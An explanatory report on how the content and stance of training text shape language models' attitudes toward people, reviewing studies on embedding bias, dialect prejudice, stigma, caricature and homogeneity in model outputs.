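# How the content of training data shapes a language model's moral attitudes toward people

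## What is a language model's attitude toward a person?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next from the words so far. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of them written by humans, and much of that writing describes what people did, what others thought of them and how they explained themselves. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, and users ask them about relatives, employees, patients and their own conduct. So it matters whether the way people appear in the training text changes how a model later judges and treats people.

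A narrower question is how a model is affected by unidealised portrayals, which include a person's faults, mixed motives or failures without reducing the person to them. Such portrayals might make a model more understanding, or they might teach it to expect the worst. No published experiment seems to have varied only this feature of the training text and then measured attitudes toward people, so the evidence comes from related work on prejudice, fictional characters, cruel or admirable examples, and the later stages of training.

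In this report, a language model's attitude toward a person or group is a stable tendency to represent, judge or treat them in a certain way. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. The tendency can be a pattern inside the network, or it can appear in the judgments the model states, its choices about who gets help or blame, or how it treats the person it is talking to. In each case, one harsh answer to one prompt is not enough to establish a tendency.

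### How text becomes an assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. The formula has no term for truth or decency. Whatever in the earlier text helps to predict the later text is worth learning, and that includes what sort of person is speaking and what the narrator thinks of him. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, an essay from the company that makes Claude, draws the consequence that a good enough predictor must learn to simulate the characters in its text,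 which the essay calls personas.

A base model, a model with no post-training, continues documents. It extends the opening of a police report with more of the report, and it may follow a confession on a forum with comfort or abuse, depending on which fits the forum.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the stages unusually well because its developers released the data for all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. In post-training, the model imitates example answers,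 learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and receives rewards for good ones. The result is an assistant with a default character in conversation, called the assistant persona.

Researchers often compare a base model with its assistant to separate what the original text taught from what post-training taught. This separation is imperfect because the base model may also have been trained on instruction data. In Olmo 3, about 6 percent of the midtraining tokens are instruction examples, so the base model has already practised answering requests. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports a possible second case. Its developers started from a base model because fiction needs characters who lie, manipulate and misunderstand, and assistants are poorly suited to writing them. After training on books alone, their model still solved roughly half of a set of school mathematics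 problems posed as instructions, and they suspect that instruction-like data had entered during midtraining.

### Where people appear in the training text

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by format and by topic. Their source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which most open training sets draw. They also calculated how the mixture changes under two common quality filters, one that favours educational pages and one that favours pages resembling a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations. The formats in which people figure most have these shares of tokens, in percent:

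| Format | Cleaned web text | Educational filter | Chatbot-likeness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, profiles, memoirs, obituaries | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

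The table has no separate row for court reports or advice columns. It counts transcripts of hearings as transcripts of speech and reporters' accounts of trials as news. By topic, crime and law make up 3.1 percent of the tokens, and social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, makes up 4.8 percent. The educational filter cuts social life to 1.3 percent, so a developer who uses it to get better science answers may remove much of the text in which people discuss how they live with one another.

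The best available figure for fiction's share of open web text is 1.9 percent, which is an upper estimate because the category also includes poems and song lyrics. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, report that 33 million of Olmo 3's roughly 3.89 billion pretraining documents, or about 0.85 percent, are labeled Literature. This figure is not directly comparable because it counts documents rather than tokens, and because the label comes from a different kind of category. Wettig and colleagues' sorting scheme places criticism and philosophy under Literature, but a book excerpt about a first date under social life.

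Collections of books raise the share of fiction in training data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction, though these made up far less than a third of all its training data. Developers can also set the proportion. *Weaver* (2024), a model built for writers, was trained on equal parts fiction and nonfiction during continued pretraining, while the largest formats in *FLUX* (2026), a curated web corpus, are knowledge articles, tutorials and product pages.

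*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on features that include conflict and focalization, which is how much the text presents events from one character's perspective. Scores for inner life were near the bottom of the scale, even though the sample deliberately favoured narrative. Pages on crime and law scored high on conflict and quite low on focalization. Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg scored high on both, and personal blogs also scored high on focalization. Since blogs hold about twelve times as many tokens as creative writing, most of the passages in a web-trained model's training text that describe failure from the perspective of the person who failed may well come from people writing about themselves rather than from novelists.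 This is an inference from studies of two corpora, and neither study tested how such text affects a model's attitudes toward people.

A small share of a model's training data can have a large effect on what it writes. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current models for 20,000 stories and found at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", in 88.3 percent of them. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of those words. The result concerns names and settings, not attitudes, but it shows that a model's habits don't simply match the proportions of its training data.

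Some direct evidence of what novels add comes from Roland and So, who trained two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words, on 2 billion words each. One version read only Wikipedia, and the other read three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version trained with novels predicted slightly fewer hidden words correctly overall (63 percent against 65), but it was better at predicting personal pronouns and words like "know", "want", "could" and "would". On unseen novels, it scored 66 percent against 54. Fiction thus helped the model predict words for who someone is, what they want and what they might do. Roland and So did not measure whether the model judged anyone differently, and web text contains a much smaller share of fiction than the quarter they used.

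### What a text depicts and the stance it takes

A text can depict a theft without expressing approval of it. Its stance is the attitude it expresses toward what it depicts, such as contempt, approval or understanding. Roland and So borrow a related distinction from the literary theorist James Phelan between characters in a novel, who pursue their own ends, and the author, who arranges them for a purpose that may be quite different. Anthropic illustrates the point with the example of children, who can learn to bully or learn to play a bully in a school play, though the words and gestures may be identical.

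Here is an invented example. A man relapses into drug use, steals from his sister, and later nurses her through an illness. A police log might run:

> 14 March: caller reports £600 and a ring missing from her flat; names brother, 34, previous for possession, using again. Officers found brother with pawn ticket and arrested him. 2 November: caller withdraws complaint, states brother is nursing her through chemotherapy.

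A cautionary tale might run:

> Neil had been clean for two years when he told himself that one night could do no harm. Within the week he had stolen their mother's ring from his sister, Carol. He later carried trays up to her when she was ill, but that never brought the ring back. His story is a warning to anyone tempted to believe what he told himself.

And a novelist might write:

> Neil picked the hair off Carol's pillow before she woke, stepping over the board that creaked, as he had in March when he was using again and came in for the ring. "You're good at that," she said, with her eyes shut. He couldn't tell which thing she meant, and he went down to warm the milk.

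All three documents contain the same basic facts, which a model could learn from any of them. It would learn little from one document about an invented man, but thousands of similar documents would teach it how often relapse appears with theft in writing, and how often theft appears with repair.

The log is richest in associations. "Previous for possession" appears a few words from "arrested", and a model trained on many logs will lower its loss by predicting the second after the first. The association partly reflects what police have reason to write down. The log mentions Carol's chemotherapy only because it closes a file, and it would not mention a brother who nursed his sister but had never robbed her. The log expresses no contempt for Neil, but training on many such logs could still give a model a negative attitude toward men like him.

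The tale's narrator has already judged Neil and mentions the nursing only as an obligation he failed to meet. A model could learn from this that relapsed men deserve such endings. It could equally learn that cautionary tales have such endings, which is knowledge about a genre and doesn't commit the model to any view of relapsed men. Both lessons improve the prediction of the last sentence, so the loss on that sentence does not distinguish between them.

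The novelist's scene is the unidealised case. It contains no verdict, and knowing how to avoid a creaking floorboard helps with both the theft and the care. To predict how the scene continues, a model has to track what Neil thinks Carol knows. It could also learn to imitate Neil at the bedside, Neil in March, Carol with her ambiguous kindness, or the narrator, who declines to settle the matter. It might pick up the narrator's patience, or only how to cross a bedroom quietly.

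### How researchers measure an attitude

The easiest measure to collect is a stated verdict. An experimenter gives an assistant Neil's story and asks it to rate, from one to seven, how wrong the theft was or how good a brother Neil is. With a base model, the experimenter can compare the probabilities of two continuations, such as "Neil was a thief" and "Neil was ashamed". But verdicts are easily disturbed. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models' judgements of concrete cases depart from their stated principles, and that their justifications change with who appears to be asking. Critics call this moral mimicry, meaning that the model reproduces the surface of moral talk without a stable organisation behind it.

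Researchers can also study a model's attitude by having it allocate help or blame instead of giving an opinion. The model might rank ten applicants for a flat, recommend a sentence, or divide responsibility between Neil and the man who sold him the drugs. Experimenters usually use matched pairs, two files that are identical except for one fact, and measure the difference in outcome. This can reveal when a model speaks of second chances but ranks Neil last among the applicants. The experimenter must also decide which facts ought to count, because it may be fair for a landlord to consider a history of theft but unfair for a nurse to do so.

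A model's conduct toward a user can be measured by making Neil himself the user. He writes that he took his sister's money and wants help telling her. Human or automated raters then score the replies for respect, accuracy and practical use, and compare them with replies to a user who makes a similar request but doesn't have Neil's history. Tone and substance need separate scores, since a gentle reply can leave out the clinic's phone number. This measure suits assistants better than base models, which process a user only as another speaker in a document.

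An internal representation is harder to measure. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The experimenter collects activations for many passages, labels each passage (say, "narrator condemns the person" or "narrator does not"), trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the test labels well, the activations contain information that tracks the label in a form a simple classifier can use. This does not show that the model uses the information when it answers, or that it shares the narrator's view, just as a person can recognise contempt in a text without feeling it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the label, such as swearing or sentence length. If the probe fails, the information may still be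 present in another layer or in a more complicated form.

Yu and colleagues use a method similar to the probe and add a causal test. They studied 14 base and instruction-tuned models, using short scenarios in which someone violates one of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the activations over its scenarios, subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction v. A new text with activation h then gets the score v·h. To check that v had not simply captured the style of their scenarios, they scored Reddit posts that people had already labelled for moral content, without showing the model the labels. For the causal test, they steered the model by replacing h with h + αv while it was answering, where α sets the strength of the steering.

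They report that the directions match human labelling, that they already exist after pretraining and change selectively in post-training, and that steering shifts the models' moral answers in predictable ways. The steering result shows that changing the representation changes the output, which a probe alone cannot show. However, their directions distinguish kinds of wrong, not attitudes toward the person who did it. Finding a direction for contempt or understanding toward Neil would require passages with the same genre and facts that differ only in stance. The three tellings above would make a bad training set because a classifier could score perfectly by distinguishing a police log from a novel.

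## Do models inherit prejudice from what is written about people?

The first clear evidence that software absorbs social attitudes from ordinary text came from word embeddings, which are much simpler than chatbots. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program computes from the words that appear near it in text. Embeddings have no post-training, so they show fairly clearly what text alone contributes.

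### An association test for words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to word embeddings. In the original test, a person sorts words using two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues instead measured how close the words' vectors were, using pretrained GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl web text.

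GloVe begins by counting. A program moves through the text and records how often each word j appears within ten words of each word i. If Xᵢⱼ is that count, training searches for vectors w and u, and constants b and c, that satisfy

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

as closely as possible across all pairs, with more weight on frequent ones. The vocabulary contains 2.2 million distinct tokens and each vector has only 300 numbers, so the vectors can't store every count separately. Training compresses the counts, and words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. Suppose that "addict" and "thief" both appear often near "arrested" and "stole". Their vectors will point in similar directions even if no sentence contains both words. An embedding can therefore associate a group with dishonesty although no writer ever called its members dishonest.

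The test measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

To compare two sets of target words X and Y, the test computes an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

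Here is an example with invented numbers. A contains "kind" and "honest", and B contains "cruel" and "dishonest".

| Target word | Mean similarity to A | Mean similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| teacher | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| addict | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| convict | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The occupations average 0.25 and the other two words average −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.24, so d is about 1.7. To see how easily chance could produce this difference, the experimenter divides the four words into two pairs in all six possible ways. Only the original division gives a difference as large as 0.40, so a random division would match it one time in six. Real tests use more words, so this probability can be much smaller.

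The effect size d cannot exceed 2, and it measures how consistently the two sets separate, regardless of how far apart they are. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would be the same. A high d therefore shows a regular pattern in the text, but not necessarily a strong one.

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier studies of people, and every association they tested had the same direction as in those studies. In each row below, the first group is closer to the first attribute.

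| Comparison | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

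The numbers in the two columns can't be compared in size, because one column describes variation among people and the other variation among words. Not every row clearly shows prejudice. For example, writers who treat mental illness as temporary may be hopeful about it or refusing to take it seriously, and the number doesn't show which.

Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words. This shows that the text contains the same preference, but not that reading made the employers discriminate.

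Embeddings pick up facts in the same way. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly each occupation word was associated with female words to the percentage of women in that job in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. GloVe cannot distinguish an accurate record of who does a job from a belief about who should do it.

### Finding the articles behind a bias

Caliskan and colleagues measured a finished embedding, so they couldn't say which documents had produced its associations. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, approached the question experimentally by removing articles from a corpus and training again. They defined the contribution of a document p to a bias B as

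ΔB = B(embedding from the full corpus) − B(embedding from the corpus without p).

Retraining once per article would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated each article's contribution with influence functions, a statistical method for calculating how much a trained system would change if a small part of its training data were removed. They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining, and the predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly.

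Their main corpus was twenty years of the *New York Times*, and their main measure was the association of science with male words and the arts with female ones. In word2vec, another embedding method, this effect was 1.35. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to it, less than 1 percent of the corpus, reduced it to 0.11, and the embedding still solved word analogies about as well as before. Removing articles at random almost never made a significant difference. The causal claim therefore holds for embeddings, since changing the text changes the association.

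Among the 50 most influential articles, those that strengthened the association were mainly about the work of male engineers and scientists. Several were obituaries, and one was a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Respectful portraits of men can thus strengthen the association without any contempt for women, if they greatly outnumber portraits of women. An article about the glass ceiling in astronomy weakened the association, presumably because it mentioned women alongside astronomy, even though its subject was their unequal pay and recognition. The stance of a text, which the previous section distinguished from what it depicts, seems to have mattered little here, as one would expect from a method that only counts neighbouring words. A large language model has more opportunity to learn stance because it predicts whole passages.

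The measurement also has a weakness. The influential articles often contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their test sets. A rare word's vector depends on few passages, so a few articles can change it substantially, and the average along with it. Brunet and colleagues reversed the bias in GloVe by removing 0.07 percent of the articles, and they attribute this partly to the test's sensitivity to rare words. The experiment shows that a small part of a corpus can control a measured association, but not that deleting a few articles would eliminate sexism from a newspaper or a model trained on it.

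In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing language models on partisan news and social media, measured the resulting political leanings, and trained the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models took on leanings from the text, and those leanings affected their detection. Models trained on left-leaning text tended to be better at recognising hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at recognising it against groups such as white people and men.

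This is closer to an attitude than a distance between word vectors is, because failing to recognise abuse of a group has consequences for its members. It also shows that pretraining text affected how a model performed a task it later learned from separate examples. But partisan corpora differ in the events they report, the insults they contain, and their stance toward the people involved. A model may miss a slur because its training text presented the slur approvingly or because the slur never appeared there. Separating these explanations would require corpora that differ only in stance.

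### Prejudice in verdicts and decisions

Dialect provides an unusually direct test of whether such associations affect models' decisions, because it can signal a speaker's background without naming it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models statements in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and in Standardized American English, without mentioning race. When the models had to judge a hypothetical defendant from such a statement, they convicted speakers of African American English more often, and in murder cases they more often chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for them.

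The dialect should not affect a verdict, so this is a clearer case of prejudice than the occupation result. The prejudice plausibly comes from training text, since American writing has long used the dialect to mark characters as poor, comic or criminal, but Hofmann and colleagues did not change the pretraining text to test that explanation. The models also had no information about the speaker's own life, so they were judging by type. The same models often described Black Americans favourably when asked about them openly.

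In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this split between open statements and less direct measures. They studied assistants that do well on explicit tests, such as questions about whether a stereotype is true. In one indirect task, the model assigned a name to each word in a list, which mixed words about work with words about home. In another, it decided which of two people should take which role. The models showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in both tasks, possibly because post-training changes what an assistant will assert more than it changes its underlying associations.

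Of the two indirect tasks, choosing who leads a workshop deserves more weight because it is closer to a decision that someone might delegate to a model. Writing "Julia" or "Ben" beside "wedding" and "salary" may only test free association, where the stereotype is the expected answer. A developer who relies only on explicit questions would miss how differently a model responds to both tasks.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) found something similar for mental illness and addiction in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave models short descriptions of people with particular conditions and asked questions from surveys of public stigma, such as whether one would be willing to work closely with the person. Models expressed more stigma toward people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than toward people with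 depression.

The man who relapsed in the previous section's three tellings would meet this kind of response before anyone read his history. However, a model has no colleagues, so a survey question about whom it would work with may measure its estimate of how the public would answer rather than its own tendency to refuse help. Having it rank applicants would be a stronger test.

Small grammatical changes can affect verdicts too. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) started with 550 sentences about what someone deserves, half of which human annotators had judged reasonable. One example is "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard"; another gives irresponsibility as the reason for deserving a pet. They wrote 27 versions of each sentence, changing the pronoun or adding a name or a phrase such as "as a woman",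 for a total of 14,850. Nine models then labelled every version fair or unfair.

The models judged sentences about "he", "she" or "they" to be "fair" more often than the same sentences about "you". In a small Llama 3 model the gap reached 36 percentage points. Every model judged women's claims fair more often than men's, and most models favoured non-binary people over both. Fernandes and colleagues report the same two gender gaps for Grok 4 and for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests a copying error in the figures for at least one of them. GPT-4o Mini, whose figures don't have this problem, labelled claims by non-binary people fair 5.2 points more often than women's and 9.8 points more often than men's.

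GPT-4o Mini was also less accurate for non-binary people, agreeing with the human labels 4.6 points less often than it did for women. Half the sentences carry each label, so this difference can be combined with the 5.2-point difference in leniency. Of the claims that annotators had judged unreasonable, the model accepted about 10 points more when the claimant was non-binary rather than a woman (5.2 + 4.6), while its acceptance of reasonable claims hardly changed (5.2 − 4.6). A favourable attitude toward a group can distort judgement much as an unfavourable one can, and a measure that counts only favourable verdicts would record this as an improvement.

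The wording of the sentences may explain part of the effect. "As a man, I deserve a raise" sounds as though the speaker is offering his sex as a reason, which makes the claim seem less fair. That can't be the whole explanation for men's lower scores, because some versions simply use "he" and "she". Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and inclusion, and that text addressed to "you" contains many commands, warnings and corrections. They did not investigate either cause. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the exact gaps may differ in later systems.

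If the conjecture is right, the favourable attitude comes from sympathetic treatment in the training text. That would be an example of stance affecting judgement, an effect the newspaper experiment could not detect. But many other things might produce the same scores, including post-training that discourages negative statements about minorities.

### What a search of the training data can establish

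One way to investigate such conjectures is to search a model's training data for the words it produces. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for moral reasoning in *One Model, Many Morals*, using OLMo 2, an Olmo 3 predecessor whose training data is also open. Their tool, OLMoTrace, finds training documents that share word-for-word phrases with a model's answer and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the answer.

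They searched the training data for text matching 26,382 English answers to moral questions. About 3.1 percent of the generated tokens overlapped with the retrieved training passages, mostly in the reasoning rather than the final decision. The overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. More than 90 percent of the retrieved documents came from a large web crawl, and 96.4 percent came from pretraining data.

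These figures make it unlikely that the model was copying memorised moral verdicts, but they are much weaker evidence of where its attitudes came from. Nearly all of a model's training text comes from pretraining, so even a random search would return mostly pretraining documents. The search also matches only wording, so it would miss a prejudice spread over thousands of police reports that share no distinctive phrase. It would also match a common phrase like "it is important to consider" to many documents that had no particular influence. Farid and colleagues state that their matches do not establish that any document caused a judgement.

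Low overlap also has several possible explanations. The model may have drawn a general pattern from many documents, as Farid and colleagues suggest. It may just as well have learned the pattern in post-training and expressed it in vocabulary from the web. Tracing is most useful for finding candidate documents, which an experimenter can then remove before training again, as Brunet and colleagues did with newspaper articles. Retraining a large language model takes far more compute than retraining an embedding, and the candidates would have to include passages that express the attitude in different words.

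The comparison across languages in the same study makes it harder to argue that models simply inherit the judgements in their training text. Farid and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had answered. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The Hindi score is lower than one might expect if a model's judgements followed the text of each language community. When OLMo 2 answered in Hindi, the retrieved documents were overwhelmingly in Hindi, though this is partly because the search looked for exact Hindi phrases.

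They also tested whether the values people in each community reported predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none did significantly. This means nobody can infer a model's attitude in a language from the attitudes of the people who speak it. The training text may still have affected the models' choices, because a community's writing is an uneven sample of its views and the models were trained on far more English than any other language.

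### Does a model value some lives more than others?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value a life in Nigeria or Pakistan more highly than one in the United States. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, some of which involved saving different numbers of people from different countries. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the numbers predicted the choices.

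The result is expressed as an exchange rate, and the calculation magnifies small differences. Suppose that the utility of saving N people from a country is a·ln N + b, where a sets how quickly the value grows with the number of people and b is higher for countries the model favours. If two countries share the same a, then saving N₁ people from the first is worth as much as saving N₂ from the second when

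N₂ / N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

With a = 0.5, a difference of 1 between the b values gives an exchange rate of about 7 lives to one, and a difference of 1.2 gives about 11 to one. A modest preference in the model's choices can therefore produce a large exchange rate, and a small error in measuring that preference can change the rate considerably.

Critics argue that the leanings are unstable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models express considerably different cultural preferences depending on how the experimenter presents the question. Asking a model to choose between two groups of people also forces it to state a preference, even if it would otherwise treat them equally. If the wording, a habit learned in post-training, or anything else makes it lean slightly toward one answer, the fitted utilities will show that lean as a difference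 in how much the model values each group's lives.

Averaging over many phrasings and reversing the order of the options can remove some of these effects. Mazeika and colleagues also found regular patterns across large numbers of choices, which is evidence against pure noise. But a preference can be consistent in one question format and disappear in another. A claim about how a model values people should therefore rest on several kinds of decision, including some that offer the option of counting the lives equally.

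Even if the preference proves stable, its source remains unproven. The reported ranking places American lives below those in some other countries, even though American news and fiction fill much of the English web and give American deaths a great deal of attention. A model that simply absorbed this emphasis might be expected to favour American lives. The ranking could come from text about global poverty, post-training that rewards concern for disadvantaged people, or the forced choice itself. Testing whether the text is responsible would require varying the coverage of deaths in different countries, training otherwise identical models on each version, and giving them all the same choices in several formats.

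## Do models learn people as individuals or as types?

A model can portray a group fairly on average and still make its members seem much alike. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) cites psychological studies in which people who saw a group as more varied also stereotyped and discriminated against its members less. Those studies concern people, but they give a reason to ask how much variety a model has learned. The question matters especially for unidealised cases, because a man who robs his sister and later nurses her fits neither the type of the addict nor that of the devoted brother.

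### How a common trait becomes a universal one

Suppose that 60 percent of the fictional detectives in a training corpus drink too much. A model reads the opening of a detective story and assigns probability q to the drinking version. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A model that made nearly every detective a drinker, with q = 0.99, would have a loss of 1.85. Pretraining therefore penalises the stereotype, and a well-trained base model that picked its words in proportion to their probabilities would still write four sober detectives in ten.

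The model writes fewer sober detectives when the software that picks its words favours likely ones. A setting called temperature, T, controls this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the detective example, the original odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and temperature changes them to 1.5^(1/T).

| Temperature | Generated detectives who drink |
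|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Post-training can have the same effect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that human raters tend to prefer typical-sounding text, independently of its other merits. In the usual form of reward training, the optimal policy multiplies each original probability p by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward includes a typicality bonus of α ln p, the new probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α/β = 4, 88 percent of the model's detectives are drinkers, even at a temperature of 1.

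The distortion grows with the number of traits a character has. If ten independent traits are each present in 60 percent of the detectives in a corpus, only about six detectives in a thousand have all ten. Software that always chose the likelier version of each trait would produce the same detective every time, with all ten traits.

### Caricature

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being a member of some group and describe themselves, then identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions from those of white people and men. The models' self-descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions that people had written from the same prompts. Many of the words were compliments. Black women, for instance, were often described as "strong" and "resilient", so a filter for insults would have removed little.

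A prompt that supplies only a group label is likely to produce a stereotype, since the model has nothing else to go on. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, therefore also gave the simulated person a topic. GPT-4 stayed on topic when it spoke as "a person" about computers and electronics, but turned to matters of identity when it spoke as a non-binary person. They call such answers caricature if they can be distinguished from those of an unspecified person and exaggerate what is characteristic of the group at the expense of the topic.

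For the first part, they generated 100 answers from each simulated speaker and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the default answers. An accuracy near 50 percent would mean that the group label had made no detectable difference. For the second part, they built an axis V in the space of sentence embeddings. One end represents words typical of the group when it has no topic, and the other represents words typical of the topic when it has no particular speaker. The exaggeration score is

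(c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀),

where c is the average cosine between V and the answers under test, c₀ is the same figure for an unspecified person discussing the topic, and c₁ is the figure for the group member with no topic. With invented values of c = 0.1, c₀ = −0.2 and c₁ = 0.3, the score is 0.6, so the answers have moved more than half of the way from the subject to the stereotype.

GPT-4 caricatured political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups most, and it did so most on general, uncontroversial topics. The topic result is informative because group membership gives people little reason to differ on such topics. However, the baseline, "person", is not neutral. Cheng and colleagues point out that English writers often use the word as though it meant a man, so the score partly measures distance from that default.

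### Sameness within a group

A model could avoid caricature and still tell the same story about every member of a group. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each in July 2023. The texts were about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats that included biographies, funny stories and tragic ones, with 500 texts for each combination. The researchers converted each text into an embedding and compared it with the other 499 from the same prompt, using the average similarity to measure how alike the texts were. They call it homogeneity bias when texts about some groups are more alike than texts about others.

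Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037, and for some groups, which gender's texts were more alike depended on the embedding model. The racial gaps appeared with all seven ways of computing similarity. This agreement is better evidence than the very small reported standard errors, because each text is used in 499 comparisons, so the roughly 13 million comparisons are far from independent.

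GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority, which partly explains why the texts about minority characters were more alike. The difference in similarity remained when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, and when they compared only texts about other subjects. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both heroes defy stereotypes through compassion and inspire others to rise above prejudice. The portraits are admiring and nearly interchangeable, and neither man has a fault or a job.

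In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models playing members of a demographic group answer more like real members or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered open questions as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered the same questions in the role of a member. The researchers used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of the two human groups.

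The table gives the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | What it is like to be such a person (of 24) | Opinions on which identity may bear, such as immigration (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

Because the six measures overlap, these results are not 24 or 48 separate confirmations. The effect was absent on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a phrase was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. In one example of the effect, GPT-4 was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision and explained that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border.

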